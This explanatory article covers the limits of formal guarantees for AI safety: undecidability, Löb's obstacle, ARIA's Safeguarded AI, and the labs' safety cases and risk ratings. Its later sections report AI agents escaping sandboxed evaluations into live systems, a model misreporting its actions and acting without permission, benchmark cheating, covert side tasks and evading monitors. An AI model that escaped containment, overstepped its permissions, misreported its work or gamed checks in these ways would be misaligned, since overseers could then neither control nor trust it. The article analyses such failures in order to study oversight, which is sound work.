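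The guarantee is also narrow, because the agent might still persuade an administrator to delete a backup, or corrupt the live data so that every new backup is worthless. If the company needs to remove old backups, it can give that job to a short separate program with fixed rules, which engineers could verify far more easily than a language model.

The access controls themselves have to work, and in 2026 AI agents got out of several environments that were supposed to contain them. Formal proof can help here too. seL4 is the core of an operating system and keeps programs separate from each other, and engineers have proved that its code meets its specification. Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries people. The original proof, published in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of code and took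 about 20 person-years. It assumed that the hardware and the program that translates the code for the machine were correct, so this guarantee also depends on a model.

### Where does Safeguarded AI stand?

The most prominent attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, known as davidad, led it when it began in 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's work against a specification before the work took effect.

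The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought it would probably have selected no team anyway. It moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann then took over from Dalrymple and, in her May 2026 plan, judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

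ARIA is still funding the work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight new projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also has an open call that it reviews every quarter, and it expects to fund a small number of projects this way. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

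The new plan still includes power grids, medical devices and other physical systems, but as later steps. Its first targets are closer to the permission proof than to a proof that a frontier model will never cause harm. The main uncertainty is how much effort the proofs will take. Ammann acknowledges that this effort has historically risen steeply with the size of a system, and the programme relies on AI to change that. If it can, a company might one day buy a storage service with verified access controls, but the company would still have to find any tokens it had forgotten about.

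## Could one procedure certify every safe system?

The permission verifier is sound but incomplete. For programs in general, no verifier can be both sound and complete, however much computing power a developer has. The proof starts with the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always correctly determines whether the program will stop on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

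Suppose a procedure H could correctly determine whether any program halts on a given input. We could then write a program G that takes the text of another program and uses H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text. G loops for ever if H answers "halts", and halts if H answers "loops". If we run G on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong in both cases.

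We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no method can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never halt. If such a method existed, we could run it alongside the program, and one of the two would eventually finish. That would solve the halting problem, which is known to be unsolvable.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. A property is behavioural if programs that behave alike either all have it or all lack it, and trivial if every program has it or none does. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs.

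Suppose a program is safe if it never deletes a backup, and let q be a program that deletes one. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M in isolation and then behaves like q. If M never halts, the new program never starts behaving like q, so it is safe. If M halts, the new program goes on to delete a backup. A procedure that could recognise every safe program would therefore solve the halting problem.

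The theorem doesn't apply to trivial properties such as "it will delete backups or it won't". Every program has that property, so a procedure that always answers "yes" is always right. Withholding a permission also makes a property trivial, but this is useful because every program the agent can run is then safe, and no procedure has to tell safe programs from unsafe ones.

### Harm that depends on another program

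*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. It describes a program that runs M in isolation and then harms people. The program does harm exactly when M halts, so no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends the argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could include any program. It concludes that no algorithm can contain such a system, where containing it means stopping it whenever it would do harm and otherwise letting it act. It argues that formal verification is unlikely to help, because verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, while a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty would need the state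 of the world as its input.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge disagreed in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while developers want to verify particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER added that engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, although its behaviour might still be hard to predict in practice.

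Undecidability never applies to a single program, because either the procedure that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" is right about it, though we may not know which. Certifying a particular program depends on whether anyone can find a proof that it is safe.

Busy beavers illustrate this. A busy beaver is a tiny program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all programs with the same number of internal states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 five-state programs seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof, but no general method can do the same for every number of states.

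CSER's other suggestion helps less with a coding agent, because the agent's job includes writing and running new programs. But a system that can run any program may still have limits that are easy to prove. A computer with no network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, and none of them will wipe a remote server. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. That may be true of some of the AI's behaviour but not of the behaviour a customer cares about. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, is pessimistic about general guarantees but accepts that these worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

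Alfonseca and colleagues also say that any practical method will, at best, have a small but positive error rate. That holds for a method that must classify every program as safe or unsafe. But a sound verifier can avoid approving any unsafe programs if it may reject some safe ones.

### Systems built to halt

If halting is the obstacle, a developer could build only systems that always halt, as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation on each input, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, a verifier could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs.

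Since that is usually impractical, they suggest filtering the outputs with a "judge function" that checks each one and replaces it with a harmless default if it is unacceptable. If the judge is correct and halts, no unacceptable output gets through. For the backup agent, the judge could block commands that delete backups. It would also have to consider sequences of commands, because the agent might move the backups to a temporary volume and then delete that volume.

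An agent runs a model in a loop that may never end, even though each reply does. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer checking a billion cases a second would take about 38 million years to check that many.

They also claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, which is true only if the inputs are also limited. Suppose that on request number n an agent runs a program M for n steps and deletes a backup if M has halted by then. The agent finishes every request, but it is safe on all requests only if M never halts, which no procedure can decide for every M. Their neural network avoids this problem because its inputs have a fixed length.

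Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable system isn't necessarily aligned with what people want. A verifier may always give a result for such a system, but that result may be that the system is unsafe.

### Which safety rules can evidence confirm?

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks what a gatekeeper could establish about AI-written programs from their code. The gatekeeper decides which programs may run, and every verdict needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a machine can check. Finding a certificate may take any amount of time, but checking one must always end.

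The answer depends on the requirement. The table adapts the paper's three examples to the backup agent.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm compliance in every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete a backup | Yes, by running the program until it deletes one | No, because the next step might delete one |
| Publish the same report whatever a secret password is | No, because a missing line may only be late | No, because reports that match so far may differ later |
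| Eventually answer every request | No, because the answer may still come | No, because any record covers only finitely many requests |

For these reasons, watching a program isn't enough. A gatekeeper can also read the code, so the proof has to show that reading isn't enough either. It does this using programs whose compliance depends on whether M halts.

For confidentiality, the example is a program that immediately publishes "0" if the secret is one password. If the secret is another password, the program runs M and publishes "0" only if M halts. The two reports differ exactly when M never halts, so evidence can't confirm every leak. It can confirm some, such as when two reports have different words in the same place. A program that answers requests only after M has halted breaks the last requirement exactly when M never halts.

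Pérez-Acle proves a general test for rules about visible behaviour. Evidence can confirm every program in a category exactly when each one produces a finite record of events that proves it belongs there, whatever it does later, and a machine can list all such records. For example, a record of a deletion proves that a program deletes something, but a record with no deletion so far doesn't prove that it never will.

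A company can write rules that it can confirm were followed by checking a log, such as "The agent copies the backups to a second site before it changes anything". The agent might still delete both copies later, so this rule doesn't guarantee that "the agent never deletes a backup", but it may be enough if the agent has no access to the second site.

Even a short, readable program can be impossible to certify at present. Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a counterexample and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but certifying the program would require proving the conjecture.

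### Running the checker and doing the opposite

For any sound checker, there is also a safe program that the checker can never certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker would accept, and deletes a backup if it finds one. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can use its own text in this way.

If the checker accepted a certificate for q, q would delete a backup, and the checker would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker never does that, so q never finds a certificate and never deletes anything. This means q is safe, but the checker can't certify it. The developer could add q to the list of approved programs by hand, but that makes a new checker, and the same construction produces another safe program that the new checker can't certify.

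This program resembles the agent that defies an announced forecast, except that it computes the verdict itself. Its length is at most that of the checker plus a fixed amount of extra code. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and the extra code was about 940 characters each time. A company loses nothing by rejecting these programs, because they do no useful work. The construction rules out a complete checker, but it doesn't show that a sound one would reject many programs that customers want.

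### What does a time limit change?

Suppose every program must stop after T steps. A gatekeeper can then run a program for T steps in a sandbox to determine whether it would delete a backup. The question is decidable, but this method takes as long as running the program.

No checker that is always right can finish well within the time limit on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of the verdict, deleting a backup if the verdict is "safe" and doing nothing if it is "unsafe". If the checker finishes early enough for the program to act on the verdict, the verdict is wrong. To be right about this program, the checker has to use roughly the whole time limit.

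Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs designed to make them fail, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated every step up to the limit was always right. The other seven, including one that simulated half the steps, were wrong at every limit. A faster checker can be sound only if it leaves some programs unapproved.

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about their behaviour is decidable in principle. But a program with just 100 bits of memory can be in about 10³⁰ different states. Going through them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

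### Approving some safe programs and no unsafe ones

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Let O be the programs it must approve for the company to get its work done, and let P be all the safe programs. It needs a set A of approved programs such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If a procedure can decide what belongs to A, the gatekeeper can approve everything the company needs and nothing unsafe, even if no procedure can decide what belongs to P.

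For example, if the company needs programs that read files, edit code and make new backups, it could limit A to programs written in a small language with no deletion command. The permission verifier uses the same principle.

Some widely used systems already work like this. The Linux operating system can run small extension programs, called eBPF programs, inside its core. A verifier approves an extension only if it can prove the extension is safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. With proof-carrying code, the programmer supplies a safety proof with the program, and the recipient only has to check the proof.

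A simple list may exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every system in a class of very small models. A rule that approved only systems containing no forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A programmer can often rewrite a useful program to meet such a rule, so the loss may be smaller in practice.

### Would a short test catch most unsafe programs?

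The proofs rely on programs designed to be difficult. To see how often such programs arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they eventually performed a forbidden operation.

The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and approved it if nothing forbidden had happened. An 8-step test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24. For the 24-instruction programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and no test of 128 steps or more missed any.

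The sample contained about 35,000 unsafe programs, and none were missed at 128 steps. By the 3/n rule, this supports a miss rate below about one in 12,000 for random programs of this kind. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty is "adversarial, not typical".

The result doesn't support a 128-step test for real agents. The simulation left out programs whose behaviour its methods couldn't determine, and those may include the ones most likely to do damage late. Also, each step is a single basic instruction, and an ordinary computer runs 128 of them in a tiny fraction of a second. Programmers may also have good reasons to delay an action. For example, a script that deletes every backup older than 90 days won't delete a new backup for 90 days, so a short test on fresh data would miss the deletion even though nobody tried to hide it.

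The Goldbach program passed every test, up to a million steps. A similar program, which would act on finding a square of at least one million, failed at step 1,001. The simulations show that long delays are rare among short random programs, but Pérez-Acle doesn't claim that they estimate how real agents behave. Unlike a random program, an agent that can recognise a test has a reason to delay.

### Löb's theorem

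A certificate for today's agent may not cover the version that replaces it, especially if the agent writes that version itself. One precaution would be to let the agent make only changes it can prove safe. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such an agent could prove about its own reasoning.

Let F be a formal theory with enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. Write Pr(A) for the statement "F has a proof of A". Löb's theorem says:

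if F proves Pr(A) → A, then F proves A.

So F can prove "if A is provable in F, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. The proof assumes that F proves Pr(A) → A, then constructs a sentence L that F proves equivalent to "Pr(L) → A", using the same kind of self-reference as the program that contains its own text.

1. If F has a proof of L, it also has a proof of Pr(L) → A, because the two are equivalent.
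2. If F has a proof of L, it can check that proof, so it also proves Pr(L).
3. Together these give a proof of A. F can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves Pr(L) → Pr(A).
4. Since F proves Pr(A) → A, it also proves Pr(L) → A.
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so F proves L. By step 2 it also proves Pr(L), and step 4 then gives A.

Let A be the claim "deleting this backup is safe". If an agent could prove in F that A is true if F proves it, then F would prove A, whether or not the deletion is safe. If F could prove this for every claim, it would prove every claim, including 0 = 1, and a safety proof in F would be as worthless as approval from a verifier that approves every agent.

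### Can an agent trust its successor?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequence for self-improving systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in F that the action is safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule using F. Building the successor is itself an action, so the agent must first prove in F that building it is safe.

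The agent can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it can't foresee which ones a more capable system will find. It needs a general proof that any action the successor proves safe is safe. That means proving Pr(A) → A for every claim A that an action is safe, and by Löb's theorem a theory that can do so already proves every action safe. An agent with a sound theory therefore can't use this argument to approve a successor that reasons in the same way. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, as an inability to form trust, where trust means being able to prove that whatever later agents conclude will be true.

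The agent could instead approve a successor with a weaker theory, if its own theory can prove the weaker one sound. That successor could approve another with a still weaker theory, and so on. Each generation could prove less than the one before, even though the process is meant to produce improvement.

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), treat this as part of the broader problem of making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable, even if those versions are far more intelligent. The name refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that people can't predict in detail what a more intelligent mind will do. The agent's reasoning has to be abstract, because an agent that could work out its successor's every action in advance wouldn't need to build it.

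The obstacle applies to an agent that uses F to justify relying on F. A developer who has independent reasons to trust F can accept proofs in F, just as mathematicians accept proofs in theories that can't prove their own consistency. The developer's trust is then an assumption of the guarantee.

The obstacle also disappears when the proof doesn't depend on the successor's reasoning. If no future version can obtain permission to delete a backup, the first agent can prove that none of them will delete one, whether or not their own proofs are right.

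Current coding agents that edit their own code don't usually wait for a proof. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports that recent systems try many changes and favour versions that score well on programming benchmarks. It also reports a mismatch between these scores and an agent's potential to improve itself further. If a score is an unreliable guide even to later performance, it is weak evidence that later versions will obey a safety rule.

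### Does safety survive self-modification?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether it does. Let Φ be an update rule that turns the text of any program x into the text of its next version, Φ(x). For a safety property P, the paper considers the set of programs whose status stays the same:

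x has P if and only if Φ(x) has P.

The theorem applies to update rules that depend only on what a program does. It assumes that a program with no output lacks P before and after the update, and that at least one program loses P. Whether the update leaves a program's P status unchanged is then a non-trivial behavioural property, so by Rice's theorem no procedure can decide it for every program.

The paper then draws the stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will have P, even if we know that the current version does. This doesn't follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, P is "gives an answer for every input", and the update makes a program run for ever on every input except 0. No updated program has P, so a procedure that always answers "no" is correct. The undecidable part was whether the current version has P, which we are assumed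 to know.

Under some update rules, knowing that today's version of an agent is safe doesn't make it decidable whether the next version will be. Suppose each agent in a group only prints the text of some program. An update replaces the agent with one that runs the printed program and deletes a backup if that program halts. All the current agents are safe, but no procedure can tell for every one of them whether its successor will be.

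A system whose behaviour keeps changing can still have a lasting certificate. Gumbau Mezquita concludes otherwise by confusing a procedure that works for every system with a proof about one system. Suppose a company retrains its agent every week, and the backup server's permissions stop the agent from deleting backups. If neither the agent nor the retraining process can change those permissions, the agent may behave differently each week, but no version can delete a backup. This invariant holds even if the same update rule would make some other agent unsafe.

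The paper raises a similar objection to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that a verifier can check any one finite system, but points out that no algorithm can certify every safety claim that holds across all possible finite systems. However, a company needs a guarantee only for the servers and updates it uses.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help either, because a supervisor able to verify everything a general AI does would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor. This objection applies to a supervisor that must predict all of the agent's behaviour, but not to an access control.

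## What do the safety claims made for current models certify?

An access control can protect backups from every version of an agent, but the companies that make the most capable models want to make a broader claim, that a model is safe enough to train, use or sell. They support this claim with tests, monitoring and written argument, and increasingly hope to organise the evidence into a safety case, a format that older safety-critical industries developed.

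### How is a safety case built?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A system can meet that standard and still carry some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the argument can succeed or fail.

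The argument divides one main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that people can inspect. For the backup agent, the main claim might be "the agent will not cause this company to lose any backups this year". It could rest on three smaller claims: that none of the agent's tokens can delete a backup, that no administrator will delete one at the agent's request, and that nobody will change the permissions. An inventory of tokens would support the first claim, and approval records and a change log would help support the other two.

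All three have to hold. If each has a 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6%. Safeguards that back each other up, such as a second set of backups, can reduce the risk much further if they fail independently.

### Why does Anthropic rate the risk as "low"?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". A misaligned model is one that acts on aims its developer didn't intend. For the reasons behind the rating, Anthropic refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which has much the same structure as a safety case. Its core argument consists of eight claims:

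| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
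| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Some of these claims back each other up. If a model turns out to be misaligned, the safeguards may still prevent a catastrophe. The claim about threat modelling has no such backup, because safeguards designed for known routes to harm may not cover a route that nobody considered. An overlooked route could account for most of the total risk, much as an error in the world model can when the proof itself is strong.

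Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence for the claim that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It judges such misalignment unlikely based on its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how the models were trained. The conclusion is stronger than any of these four judgments, which is reasonable if they are at least partly independent. If each kind of evidence divided the odds of misalignment by 3, four independent kinds would divide them by 81. But if all four shared a blind spot, together they might provide little more evidence than one alone.

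The rating doesn't rule out a catastrophe, and it doesn't cover smaller harms. An agent could delete a customer's backups every week without causing what most people would call a catastrophe. Much of the argument also concerns the use of models inside Anthropic, which considers catastrophic harm through outside use unlikely by comparison and only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

A rating of "low" is hard to refute. Even a catastrophe wouldn't strictly refute it, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and nobody can check the rating's calibration without a number. The supporting claims are easier to test. Anthropic lists four ways its argument might fail: models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find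 and more harmful than it expects.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, soon provided evidence on the first of these. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, but kept the rating at "low".

Anthropic had previously rated the risk lower. In a report on Claude Opus 4.6, it argued that the risk of a model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". As late as July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" after companies disclosed what models had already done in cybersecurity evaluations, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty.

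### Is a better score a safety claim?

Anthropic published its Risk Report before it released Opus 5.5, so applying the report's conclusion to that model requires a comparison. Anthropic made this kind of argument in the card for Opus 5, reasoning that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed, and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test, but it works less well when the new model is better in some respects and worse in others than the earlier one.

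Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or to act outside its boundaries. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports that in an automated audit of about 2,000 scenarios, Opus 5.5 attempted to exceed its constraints about 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. All the confirmed attempts were of low severity, and the model reported them itself. But when Anthropic tested agents without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated.

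An 85% reduction helps a customer who has backups, but it doesn't rule out a deletion. Suppose the older model had exceeded its constraints in 20 of the 2,000 scenarios and the new model in 3. At that rate, a million similar tasks would still produce 1,500 attempts. Customers' tasks may well provoke far fewer than an audit designed to look for trouble, but customers can't work out how many from the percentage alone.

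A rate from a single test is more informative, provided the test is clear. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. That would be 15,000 attempts in a million such runs. The risk to anything outside the sandbox also depends on how well the sandbox works, because an attempt can fail.

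### What does "we cannot rule it out" exclude?

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model reaches that level if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find unknown security flaws at all levels of severity in many hardened real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

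Let C be the statement that Astra has this capability. Logicians write ◇C for "C is possible", which means the same as "not □ not C". If □ means "present evidence establishes that", OpenAI was asserting ◇C. The announcement is compatible with Astra having the capability or lacking it, but it implies that OpenAI had not already shown Astra to be below the threshold.

OpenAI also treated the possibility as a reason to act. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company extended its stricter monitoring to all use of Astra with tools after making the assessment on August 7. A company with backups could apply the same rule and withdraw one of its agent's tokens if it can't rule out that the token gives access to the backup store. It would have good reason to do so before finding out whether the token does.

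Testers can establish a capability more easily than they can establish its absence. Success at the required tasks shows that a model can do them, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or other tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) reported that, after gathering more evidence, the company now believed Astra met the threshold.

OpenAI's August definition of the capability required success "without human intervention", while its September description refers to a model that works "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs one hint an hour would fit only the September wording. OpenAI may have wanted plainer language, but the difference could matter for a model near the threshold.

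Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI had just announced that the model itself could do serious damage, so the claim that the release was safe enough is about those protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. OpenAI accepted this drawback, which is typical of an incomplete verifier, but nobody has shown that the safeguards are sound, meaning that they never let a harmful action through.

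### When isolation failed

In July, OpenAI ran agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that it meant to keep isolated. Hundreds of them coordinated and gained access to live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chief executive Sam Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident to date, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also had such incidents.

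The agents had a way out that the testers believed they had closed. The statement "If the environment is isolated, the agents can't harm anyone outside it" was still true, but the environment wasn't isolated. Similarly, a conditional proof about an AI system can still be valid but doesn't guarantee safety when its world model leaves out a connection.

This assumption matters more during training than after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

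After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, strengthened the isolation, reduced the agents' standing privileges and expanded its monitoring. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff should then pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

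Monitoring of this kind can stop an attack that takes hours, but it would have done little for PocketOS, whose agent did its damage in nine seconds. An alert that arrives after an irreversible action can limit further damage but can't support a claim that the action will never happen.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet controls in September and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. By November it had concluded that it should not rely on isolation alone, and that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access.

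OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape. This testing provides better evidence than a clean record from agents working on other tasks, because the tests target the assumption that failed. But even if these teams find no way out, a later, more capable model may still find one.

### What a failed test can establish

Tests are much better at refuting a safety claim than at establishing one. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken. She said it was also more likely to push ahead on a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

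A few hundred tests can expose a common fault. A model that oversteps its permission on 1% of tasks has about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 independent tests. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, the model would have to complete about 3 million such tests without a failure.

A bad result is also harder to dismiss than a good one. A model that recognises a test is more likely to behave better than worse because of it, although a very artificial scenario could provoke behaviour that customers would never see. OpenAI needed only to refute the claim that GPT-6.1 Astra was ready, which didn't require knowing how often the model would overstep in ordinary use.

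The decision also shows that OpenAI's release process can reject a model that the company would have liked to sell, but not how many dangerous models the process would miss. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned, argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable.

### One model, three time horizons

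Someone has to decide what counts as a failure before a test can refute anything. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

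The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. A model cheats when it passes the automated check of its work without doing the task as intended. If testers count those runs as successes rather than failures, the success rate and the time horizon are both higher.

Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three scores but not under the third. The best score to use depends on what the company wants to know. Someone who hires the model to do honest work should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about agents evading controls might be most interested in the cheating itself.

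A similar choice affects how a company counts incidents. Thezvi wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model tries to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise a badly misaligned model could have a clean record because safeguards stopped it, and the company might then give it access to something with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before they take AI past a series of agreed thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary published on December 1, notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the first check. No model can fail that check until someone specifies both.

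### Do audits examine the model or the developer?

On September 28, OpenAI published guidelines for a different kind of check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It expects such cases to be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

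*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines cover training but not deployment. Under them, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and stop a run if this recognition passes a set threshold. Developers should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring, and store records where nobody can alter them. Thezvi adds that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve a run, and that staff would record dissents beforehand.

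Most of these are procedures. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed them all, but a developer that had might still train an unsafe model. Thezvi thinks full adoption would greatly improve on present practice but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases. It had also agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

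| Claim | What would refute it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | A training task that rewarded it | Subversion that appears without a reward |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming (simulated attacks) do not elicit it | One test that elicits it | Tests that nobody has tried |
| Models have not attempted it during internal use | One recorded attempt | Attempts that nobody noticed, and all later use |
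| The reasoning behind it would be detectable | A known example that the monitors miss | Subversion without visible reasoning |

These claims concern the models and their monitoring, and evidence could refute each one. The third depends on the fourth, because an empty log is reassuring only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. The fourth could also be true simply because no model ever attempts subversion, so Apollo would need examples it knows to be subversive to test it properly.

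Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

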